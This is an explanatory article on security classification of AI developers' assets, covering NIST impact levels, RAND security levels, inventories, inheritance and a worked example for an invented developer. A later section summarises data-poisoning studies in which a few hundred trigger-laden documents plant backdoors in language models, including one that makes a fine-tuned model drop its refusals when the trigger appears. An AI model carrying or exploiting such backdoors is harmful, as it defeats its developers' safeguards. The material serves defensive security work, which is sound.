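# Classifying data in AI development: tiers for training data, inference data, evaluation material and model weights

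## What is classified, and what a tier does

Data classification means sorting information by the harm that would follow if someone stole, altered or destroyed it, and setting rules for handling each class. Governments do this with state secrets, companies with customer records and trade secrets, and AI developers with the material they use to build, test and run their models. Each class is a tier, and the most restricted is the top tier, whatever its name in a particular scheme. The rules for AI developers come from standards that bind US federal agencies and that others may adopt, from drafts by non-profit groups, and from commitments that companies have written for themselves. No single law or standard prescribes which tiers a developer must have.

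### The material, from collection to use

Training data for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts with text, images and code, much of it from the public web or commercial data sellers. The developer adds answers that people have written or ranked to show what a good response looks like, and often synthetic data, which other models generate.

Model weights are the very large set of numbers that software adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. The American research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of the largest models took up terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

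Before release, the developer tests what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. The safety evaluation material consists of the test questions, attack prompts, reference answers, grading code and detailed results. Once the model is in use, every exchange produces inference data: prompts, retrieved documents, outputs, reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before it answers) and logs.

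Material can move from one of these kinds to another. A developer that trains its next model on users' conversations turns inference data into training data. A test question that leaks onto the web may end up in a later training set, and a good score on it is then weak evidence of the model's ability. The four kinds also don't cover everything worth protecting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, also counts AI research and software among a developer's critical assets, because a rival could use them to build a comparable model.

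### Three ways to suffer a loss

Security engineers distinguish three properties of information that an attacker or an accident can damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definitions from federal law. Confidentiality means only authorized people see the information. Integrity means nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means those entitled to use it can do so reliably and on time.

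A leak of model weights is an irreversible loss of confidentiality, since nobody can recall the copies. According to RAND, the weights of at least one model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, had leaked by 2024. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Integrity can fail without any theft. An attacker might plant pages on a website that a developer is likely to collect, so that the model learns to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer may never notice this attack, which is called data poisoning. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

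If a developer encrypts its weights and then loses the only key, the weights are no longer available. The file is intact and still secret, but nobody can run the model. Protecting one property can therefore weaken another. RAND accepts this risk at its highest security level, where it recommends having no way to recover lost keys because a thief could use it too.

### From a label to a control

Many companies use four labels, or something close to them. Anyone may see public material, such as a press release. Internal material is open to employees in general, confidential material to the teams that need it, and restricted material to named people whose access someone must approve and record. AWS's *Data classification models and schemes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-hosting business now kept for historical reference, describes commercial schemes with two to five tiers, and recommends starting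 with three and using as few as make sense.

A label protects data only through the security controls that the organisation has attached to it, which are specific safeguards such as encryption or an approval rule. Because the organisation has chosen these controls in advance, an engineer who marks a file "restricted" does not have to work out how to store it, who may open it or how long to keep the access log. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published non-binding plans for its next set of safeguards. It intended to combine data classification with several clearance levels and role-specific permissions. For model weights, it also planned to require approval by more than one party, a written justification and a hardware authentication device, and to make access expire.

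Government secrecy grades work in a similar way but are backed by law. The United States grades information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The United Kingdom has used Official, Secret and Top Secret since 2014. The shared vocabulary can mislead, because "confidential" is the lowest American secrecy grade but the second-highest label in the four-part commercial scheme. Labelling a company's own weights "top secret" also does not make them legally classified.

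The American grades also measure only the harm from disclosure. As AWS explains, NIST developed a separate scheme to cover risks beyond confidentiality.

### Impact levels and the high-water mark

That scheme is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). Federal agencies must apply it to their unclassified information, except on national security systems. It is voluntary for private AI developers unless they run a system on an agency's behalf.

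An agency rates each type of information three times, once for each property, by asking how bad a loss would be:

- **Low** means a limited adverse effect. The organisation still performs its main functions, though noticeably less well, and any damage or harm to people is minor.
- **Moderate** means a serious adverse effect, with significant damage or significant harm to individuals, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries.
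- **High** means a severe or catastrophic adverse effect. The organisation may be unable to perform one or more of its main functions, or people may die.

NIST writes the result as a set of pairs:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

One of its worked examples is the control system that distributes power to a large military installation. Disclosing the live sensor readings would harm nobody, so their confidentiality is rated "not applicable". False or missing readings could be disastrous, so integrity and availability are both rated high, although a scheme based only on secrecy would put the readings in its lowest tier.

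Computers usually hold more than one type of information, and here the high-water mark comes in. For each property, the system takes the highest rating of anything stored on it. Suppose a developer has a server for testing a new model and rates its contents as follows (the ratings are only an illustration):

| On the server | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High | High | Moderate |
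| Published test questions | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Staff timetable | Low | Low | Low |
| **The server as a whole** | **High** | **High** | **Moderate** |

A second step reduces the three ratings to one. Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, the highest of the three becomes the level of the whole system, so this server is a high-impact system. The staff timetable now gets the same protection as the weights, which is wasteful, and the obvious remedy is to store it elsewhere. The maximum is only a starting point. In the power-plant example, managers raise the confidentiality rating from low to moderate because an intruder could learn something from the system's own internal information.

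NIST justifies the single rating by arguing that a compromise of one property usually affects the others eventually. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary office system but fits model weights less well, because measures that improve availability, such as spare copies, give a thief more places to steal them from.

An impact rating also depends on whose harm is counted. FIPS 199 defines impact by the effect on the organisation and on individuals, and NIST asks agencies to interpret the definitions with the national interest in mind. A developer that copied the scheme but considered only its own losses could give a file of working attack prompts a low rating, because the file's theft would put outsiders at risk but might do the company little harm.

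### Controls, baselines and overlays

The rating determines which safeguards an agency must start from. NIST's general catalogue of safeguards, Special Publication 800-53, groups them into twenty families, from access control to supply chain risk. A typical entry, CM-7(5), lets a machine run only software on an approved list. NIST revised the catalogue in August 2025, mainly to make software updates more secure (NIST, 2025).

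NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) groups controls from the catalogue into three starting sets, or baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency takes the baseline that matches its system's level, then tailors it by adding or removing controls and recording its reasons. NIST did not design the baselines for certain conditions, including insider threats and "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled intruders, often working for a state, who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Where either is present, NIST expects an organisation to need further controls. These attackers worry frontier developers most, so even the high baseline is only a minimum for protecting weights.

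Organisations usually build on that minimum with an overlay, which adapts the general catalogue to a particular technology, threat or community by adding, changing or dropping controls and by filling in values the catalogue leaves open. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft, which has no legal force, as an overlay on SP 800-53 so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new.

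NIST is preparing its own series, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which got its present name in October 2026 after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses, including the work of AI developers, and mentions training data, test data and model weights among the components to protect. So far it lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI.

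### Four scales that are easy to confuse

A classification tier rates an asset by how much harm its loss would do, so a weight file marked "restricted" keeps that label whether it sits in a guarded data centre or on somebody's laptop.

RAND's security levels, numbered SL1 to SL5, rate the defences of the system that holds the data. The same file might be stored on a laptop that meets SL1 and in a data centre that meets SL3.

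Sensitivity levels, which Thiergart and colleagues number SenL-1 to SenL-5, rate staff positions. Vetting and monitoring increase with the access a position gives.

Capability thresholds rate models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a company commitment now in version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One group of these levels concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose version 3.3 took effect in May 2026, also sets thresholds, including one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

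Google's framework links the scales by recommending a security level for a model's weights if tests show that the model has reached a critical level for misuse. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives that level as "Security Level 2+", which starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's scale includes measures against insiders only from SL3. Google may depart from the recommendation if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

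### The five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attacker a system should withstand, and sorts attackers into five matching categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks (OC2) | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
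| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, including operations that top states can mount over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The top such institutions in their highest-priority operations (OC5) | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

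The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also needs everything that SL1 and SL2 require. Up to SL4, a system "can likely thwart" the attacker its level describes, but an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to thwart only most of its attacker's operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attack as the equivalent of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and the task force hopes to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029.

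RAND's security levels address only the theft or copying of model weights, so a developer could meet SL4 and still train on poisoned data. RAND offers the measures under each level as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

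## Listing an AI developer's assets and assigning each a tier

Classification begins with an inventory, because a developer can only label the assets it has listed. The developer then names an owner for each asset, rates the harm that its theft, alteration or loss would cause, uses the rating to assign a tier, attaches a label and sets a review date. Most of these steps appear in *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), voluntary guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The guidance explains how companies that train models can apply the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains.

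### From inventory to review date

An inventory entry should give the asset's name, location and sources, and the people and programs that can access it. The Cloud Security Alliance asks model developers for a registry of every model, with its version history and training parameters, and a catalogue of all training, validation and test datasets.

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI, proposes a more detailed manifest for training data. It would list each source with its version, origin, checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), amount of text and every processing step. The paper also proposes a cryptographic record of the proportions in which the developer mixes its sources, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who changed those proportions could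 bias the model without altering any documents.

The owner decides who may use the asset and answers for its tier. The owner is usually the head of the team that made the asset, who knows how it could be misused, rather than the administrator who runs the storage. Owners may be tempted to set the tier too low so their team can work faster, or too high to protect themselves from blame, so someone outside the team has to check it.

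Owners rate the harm from a loss of each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high, following FIPS 199 or a similar scheme. They should count harm to outsiders too, although the Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to classify assets by "organizational business risk". A sentence explaining each rating helps later reviewers understand what the owner was worried about.

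A written rule then turns the ratings into a tier, so that owners who agree on the harm assign the same label. Software must be able to read the label, since scripts do most of the copying at an AI developer. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the label to stay with the data throughout its life, but a script that converts a weight file to another format writes a new file, which has no label unless a programmer made the script add one. A safe default is to give any unlabelled file the tier of the job that produced it until an owner decides otherwise.

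The Alliance sets the review at least once a year, or after a significant change. A frontier developer may train and replace several models in a year, so it is better to review when a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, when a training run ends, or when the company publishes the material. In its guide to tailoring security controls for AI, the US Defense Department (DoD, 2025) recommends checking a system's outputs at least whenever the system comes up for re-authorization, in case they need a different rating. The official who authorizes the system makes the final decision.

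### What inventories miss

Companies tend to list what they think of as their products. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) sets out RAND's recommended controls in a table for each kind of asset, and the table for model weights includes a central inventory of "production" models. A developer that followed this literally would list the model its customers use and miss many other files that a thief could run. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, one reason developers lose track of such files is that different teams usually handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and the models sit in separate storage between stages.

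Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. A long run can leave hundreds of them, and the late ones are nearly as good as the finished model. A full checkpoint also contains the optimizer state, the running statistics that the software uses to set how far to adjust each weight. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. A thief can run the model without the optimizer state but would want it in order to continue training where the developer left off.

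Engineers then make variants of the finished model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can produce a complete new set of weights, and a variant without safety training may be more dangerous than the one sold to customers. Compression stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a one-terabyte file to about 250 gigabytes, which makes the model easier to smuggle out, often with little loss of ability. An adapter is a small file of additional weights that changes how a large model behaves. Because it does nothing on its own, a team may store it like a settings file, even though it may have been trained on a customer's confidential documents.

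An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that software can search by topic. A company that lets its model search internal documents keeps the documents' embeddings in a vector database. That database may have no label even when the documents are labeled correctly. The Coalition warns that a compromised vector database could leak sensitive information from one customer to another.

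RAND recommends regular backups of the weights. Each backup needs its own entry in the asset list and the same tier as the original. Encrypting the backups helps only if the developer protects the key, which may be only 32 bytes long and can decrypt a terabyte of weights. The Cloud Security Alliance asks developers to track the keys to training data, weights and outputs from creation to revocation. DoD disposes of data stored in the cloud by destroying the encryption keys, which fails if somebody has kept an unlisted copy of a key.

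A developer can search its storage for stray copies by comparing checksums, which the Alliance already recommends for detecting tampering with checkpoints. The search finds only exact copies, because compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its checksum. The script that creates a variant therefore has to record the variant's source file.

Some valuable assets cannot be fully inventoried, including algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind progress in AI. In a separate framework for protecting these insights, RAND contrasts them with weights, which a developer can gather in one place. The insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. An inventory can include the documents, but not the knowledge engineers take with them when they move to a rival.

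### Inheritance

Developers create files much faster than owners can rate them. Inheritance solves most of this problem by giving a derived asset the highest tier among its sources. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies this idea to models in use. An output should generally have the same classification as the input, so a summary of a confidential contract is confidential. The NSA also recommends giving user feedback that goes back into a model the same security as training data.

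Model weights need their own rating because their sensitivity comes from the training. If a developer trains only on public web pages, weights that inherit their tier from the data would be rated public. Yet the training may have cost a lot of money, and the model can do things that no web page can.

NSA's version can also rate an output too low. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' letters, the model may answer a harmless question, containing only public information, with a patient's name, which is not public. A more careful rule would base the output's tier on the model's training data as well as the user's prompt.

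It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and give everything derived from an asset the same tier as the asset. Every answer from a chatbot derives from the weights, and if answers inherited the weights' tier, the company could not sell the service. A scheme therefore needs exceptions for steps that remove whatever made the source sensitive. Compressing a model does not qualify, so the compressed copy keeps the original's tier. Averaging a million users' records usually qualifies, but averaging three users' records may not.

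DoD uses "inheritance" differently, to mean the security controls a model gets from the infrastructure it runs on. A model on an encrypted server inherits the encryption, but this doesn't affect its tier.

### Aggregation

Items that are harmless individually can be sensitive together. A rival learns very little from a single invoice for computer chips, but can work out the size and location of a training cluster from a year of invoices with delivery addresses. DoD tells its organisations to consider this risk in their data security plans. NIST (2026) gives an AI-specific example in its draft outline for predictive systems. The more an attacker already knows, the more training data they can extract from a model. A partial list of data sources may therefore look harmless but still make such an attack more effective.

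The inventory is also sensitive because it gathers the locations of the weights, backups and keys in one place, which would greatly help a thief. A developer can let most staff search the names, owners and tiers of assets while showing the locations to only a few people.

It is hard to decide when a collection of documents needs a higher tier than its parts, because almost any collection reveals more than the documents do separately. An anxious security team could use this rule to restrict everything. Labels on individual files are also a poor way to mark a risk that exists only in combination, since an employee who opens 500 internal files one by one has permission for each. A workable policy lists the combinations that matter in advance, such as user conversations above a certain number, and gives each its own tier. For combinations nobody anticipated, the developer has to rely on monitoring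 for unusual downloads.

### The high-water mark

As a formula, the high-water mark for a system that holds assets with ratings r₁ to rₙ is

R = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

The formula does not account for aggregation, because the maximum of a thousand low ratings is still low. Losing a whole collection does at least as much harm as losing its worst item, and can do much more, so R is a lower limit.

In practice, people complain more often that the rule pushes everything into higher tiers. For example, if a server collects logs from every machine in the company and one debugging log contains part of a top-tier attack prompt, the server and its backups would become top-tier systems, and every analyst who reads the logs would need top-tier access. After a few more steps like this, half the company would be working in the top tier, and many more people would be in a position to leak the weights. The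 engineers could avoid this by stripping sensitive text from the logs before sending them.

FIPS 200 strengthens the effect by taking a second maximum, across the three properties. CNSSI 1253, the US instruction for national security systems, keeps the three ratings separate and selects controls for each, so a store of public web text can have strong protection against tampering without unnecessary secrecy rules. DoD policy requires its organisations to categorise all their systems under CNSSI 1253.

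### What the published guidance covers

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, used by companies worldwide. Its controls include an inventory of assets with named owners, classification by confidentiality, integrity and availability, and labelling, but it does not prescribe particular tiers. China's Data Security Law of 2021 grades data by its importance and by the harm that leaking or altering it would do to national security, the public interest, or the rights of people and organisations. The law requires stricter protection for "important" data and the strictest protection for "core" data. A national standard from 2024 calls all other data "general".

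| Guidance | Status | Model weights | Evaluation material | Who sets the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Unfinished drafts | Named as a component to protect | Test data named | Draft assumes a moderate rating for every system |
| RAND control tables | Voluntary guide | Separate table of controls | Evaluation treated as a process | The organisation |
| DoD tailoring guide | Guidance under binding department policy | Named in the advice on disposal | Test results named in the advice on disposal | System owners and authorizing officials |
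| NSA and partners | Voluntary guidance | Absent from the advice on classification | Absent from the advice on classification | The organisation |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Voluntary controls | Named | Test datasets named | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Voluntary standard with certification | No separate category | No separate category | The organisation |
| China's Data Security Law | Law | No separate grade | No separate grade | The state defines the grades; authorities list important data |

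None of the seven sets a tier for frontier model weights or for safety evaluation material. A developer that puts either in its top tier is making its own judgement, even if it holds an ISO certificate or follows all of the Cloud Security Alliance's controls.

NIST's overlays, formerly known as COSAiS, could become the most useful of these for an organisation that already uses SP 800-53, but they are far from finished. NIST describes the control list in its January outline as incomplete. The outline details 11 controls as examples and lists nearly 50 more as candidates. Its two applications are predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening résumés, which have little to do with protecting a frontier model.

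The overlay for developers is planned as one of five reports. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says the overlay could, if resources allow, link SP 800-53 controls to the critical model files covered in NIST's guide to secure development of generative AI. NIST planned to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027. As of its October 20 update, the project page listed neither draft.

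The assumed moderate rating is a bigger problem for frontier developers than the missing controls, because they would start from a weaker baseline than FIPS 199 implies for an asset whose theft could be catastrophic. NIST has invited comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

RAND covers weights in the most detail, with controls that range from encryption to badge systems. The main diagram in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* shows weights as an asset and evaluation as a process, which leaves no obvious place for a file of attack prompts. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* would restrict sensitive data by "security clearance levels" but does not define the levels, so a company would need its own scheme to apply that control.

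Under DoD's guide, staff have to account for a model's data, weights and test results before disposal at the end of the system's life. How to rate these assets while they are in use depends on the system's mission. This is reasonable for a department that runs everything from office software to weapons, but it gives a commercial developer little to copy.

The Cloud Security Alliance has the most extensive guidance on inventories. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, announced the June update, which has a separate domain for model security. Under the Alliance's guidelines, developers should classify test datasets and model files as well as training data. The example classes for training data, "public, confidential, personal data", are less helpful because the first two are levels of sensitivity and the third is a kind of content. A set of medical records would therefore belong in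 two classes at once. It is better to record the kind of content in a separate field, which can also alert the owner to legal duties.

### A worked example

Fernhill is an invented developer, and its ratings are only an illustration. An asset's confidentiality rating decides which of four tiers it gets: public for "not applicable", internal for low, confidential for moderate and restricted for high. A high integrity rating adds the mark "change-controlled", which means nobody may alter the asset without a review and a signed record. A high availability rating adds the mark "recovery copy". The full label therefore covers all three properties separately.

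| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights of the main model | High | High | Moderate | Restricted, change-controlled |
| Compressed copy of those weights | High | High | Low | Restricted, change-controlled |
| Old checkpoint from 3% of the way through training, with optimizer state | Moderate (disputed) | Moderate | Low | Confidential |
| Adapter for one customer | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Confidential |
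| Key that decrypts the weights | High | High | High | Restricted, change-controlled, recovery copy |
| Text collected from public websites | Low | High | Low | Internal, change-controlled |
| Archive of users' conversations | High | Moderate | Low | Restricted |
| Embeddings of internal documents | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Confidential |
| Attack prompts that still defeat the safeguards | High | Moderate | Low | Restricted |
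| Grading code for safety tests | Moderate | High | Low | Confidential, change-controlled |
| Complete training recipe | High (disputed) | Moderate | Moderate | Restricted |
| Published checksums of an openly released model | Not applicable | High | Low | Public, change-controlled |

The final weights rate high on confidentiality because, as RAND argues, a thief could use them almost without restraint. The attack prompts also rate high because outsiders could use them immediately. The compressed copy is as secret as the original but rates low on availability, since Fernhill can make another in an afternoon. One user's conversation would usually rate moderate, but the archive rates high because it combines many conversations. The grading code mainly needs protection from changes, because a small edit could let a dangerous model pass.

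If Fernhill took the highest of the three ratings, nine of the twelve assets would be in the top tier instead of six. The three additions would be the web text, the grading code and a list of checksums that Fernhill publishes.

The first argument was about the early checkpoint. Fernhill's security team wanted it restricted because a checkpoint inherits the tier of the run that produced it. The file also reveals the model's design, and with the optimizer state, a thief could continue the training. The researchers wanted to copy the checkpoint to an ordinary computing cluster to study how abilities develop. They pointed out that the model at that stage was worse than many that anyone can download, and that stealing it would save a thief only 3% of the training compute.

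The researchers are right about this file, but their reasoning is weaker for each later checkpoint, and nobody can name the exact point at which it fails. Fernhill therefore allows a checkpoint to be classified as confidential only if it comes from the first 3% of the run and scores below the best openly available models on tests of dangerous abilities. It includes the percentage limit because the tests could miss what a thief might achieve with more training. The lower tier affects only copies that researchers take elsewhere, since the main training servers also hold later checkpoints and get top-tier protection through the high-water mark.

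The training recipe was harder to classify. It is a single document covering the model's design, the data mixture, the training settings and notes on failed experiments. The head of research argued that restricting it was pointless because almost everything in it also appears in code and notes that 200 people use every day. An insider could reconstruct it in a week. Restricting the code and notes too would bring all 200 people into the top tier, which would make the weights less safe.

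That argument is sound for insiders but not for an outsider who breaks into one laptop. The outsider would find a few of the pieces on most machines, but the whole recipe on any that held the document. The notes on failures are also worth more together, since a rival could learn from them which expensive experiments to skip. Fernhill classifies the compiled recipe as restricted and keeps its parts at confidential. It accepts that the label will not stop a departing researcher from taking the knowledge along, and at each review it asks the owner whether anyone still needs the recipe in one document.

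## Handling training data and inference data

Neither training data nor inference data can have a single tier, because the two terms describe how a developer uses material, and that is a poor guide to the harm its loss would cause. Fernhill, for example, may train its next model on both text from public websites, which it keeps in its internal tier, and its archive of users' conversations, which it keeps in the restricted tier.

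### Five kinds of training data

A developer that sorts its training data by content might rate it like this (the ratings are only an illustration):

| Kind | Confidentiality | Integrity | What else the developer must manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Low | High | Copyright and privacy claims over individual pages |
| Licensed works | Moderate | Moderate | Proof of origin, limits in the contract |
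| Personal data | High in bulk | Moderate | Requests for access and deletion |
| Human feedback | High | High | Contractors who write or see it |
| Hazardous scientific data | High | Moderate | Access for legitimate researchers |

Anyone can buy a licensed novel, so its text is not secret. A developer restricts access to its copy because the contract requires this, and also needs a record of where the copy came from. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books at $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Tighter access rules would not have prevented this payment, because the authors objected to how the company had obtained the books.

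Personal data turns up in every other kind of data. A web crawl picks up home addresses, and people mention their illnesses while rating a chatbot's answers. European privacy law gives people the right, with exceptions, to demand that their data be deleted. A developer can comply only if it can find every copy of a record, and a tier label doesn't record where those copies are.

Feedback data needs to be kept secret because a rival could train on a file of expert answers. It also needs protection from tampering, since a small number of bad examples can change how a model behaves. Developers often hire contractors to produce this data, so many people outside the company see part of it. Showing each contractor only a few tasks limits what one person can leak, but it doesn't stop a contractor from writing bad answers on purpose.

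### How few documents it takes to poison a model

A thief gains nothing by stealing web pages that anyone can read, but an attacker can use them for data poisoning.

Earlier studies of this attack assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The team trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

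The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each began with an extract from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, so that the model would write gibberish after seeing the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

To measure success, the team used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

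perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

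Spot checks are nearly useless against an attack this small. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the study's largest models trained on about 260 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents. Getting the pages into a crawl is not hard. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

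In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team trained Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned model still refused when the trigger was absent, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer's usual tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

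Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In one of their experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills much of this gap for agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. Backdoors planted in the initial training data survived clean fine-tuning on example answers, on people's preferences and on tasks with automatically checked results. In one version, the poisoned documents simply stated as fact that a certain trigger went with a certain action, and the agent later acted on it.

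Frontier models are much larger than any in the 2025 experiment, so the number of documents needed to poison them may not be 250. Poisoning would still be practical unless that number were many thousands of times higher.

Checksums can't show that a page was honest on the day the developer collected it, so the developer has to examine the content too.

### Bringing outside data in

Thiergart and colleagues set out a procedure for this in their SL5 draft, where they treat poisoned training data as a form of malicious code. It has five steps:

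1. The developer receives all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from its internal systems.
2. Automated detectors search the data for poisoning, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other adversarial content. They check everything a model might read, including code, images and evaluation data, and apply stricter thresholds to higher-risk material such as training data.
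3. Anything the detectors flag goes into quarantine, as do files that cause errors or give ambiguous results.
4. People review the quarantined data and decide whether to clear or reject it. The developer may have them check all of it or only a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work.
5. Data that has passed screening moves to the internal systems. The developer records which version of the detectors screened it, so that it can scan the data again after a significant improvement.

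Reviewers see only what the detectors have flagged, so no human reads a poisoned page that the detectors miss. In their overview, Thiergart and colleagues say that data stays in isolation until it has completed both automated detection and human review. In their detailed controls, they ask for human review of quarantined data only. Reviewing everything would be infeasible, because one person reading 260 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would need about 1,500 years. The draft is also unclear about what happens to quarantined data outside the reviewers' sample. The cautious reading is that it stays in quarantine.

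The process therefore depends entirely on the second step, detection, which Thiergart and colleagues concede is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They call detection an open research problem and don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come, but they still require developers to invest in the research and build the staging area.

The staging area is still worth having because it stops crude attacks, and the screening records let a developer work out which models trained on a source that later proves bad. The same scans could look for test questions that have leaked onto the web. But even a developer that follows the procedure exactly can't assume its model is free of backdoors, so it also needs to limit what the model can do once it is running.

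### Grading biological data by what a model could learn

A small share of biological data needs more secrecy than web text does. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about viruses. The levels depend on the abilities the data could give an AI model, and each higher level has stricter controls.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Examples of added controls |
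|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Audit logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross species, persist or evade detection | Accredited users | Hardware keys, watermarks |
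| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the use | Secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains | Advance screening of users | Facial recognition, recorded provenance |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. British health researchers already work like this with patient records, although not for large AI training runs.

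The case for the levels rests on experiments that left data out. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data, and the model then did badly on tasks about human viruses. When some of the proposal's authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting the viruses' sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

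That result supports the link between data and ability, but it also shows that someone with an open model and the missing sequences can undo the exclusion. Many such sequences are already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules only to newly created data. The scheme can therefore be more useful at the upper levels, where the data comes from expensive laboratory work that fewer people have done.

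The upper levels depend on an assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to require functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. This could be wrong, and they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn the dangerous abilities from large amounts of BDL-1 data, strict controls on BDL-3 and BDL-4 will not address the risk, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels.

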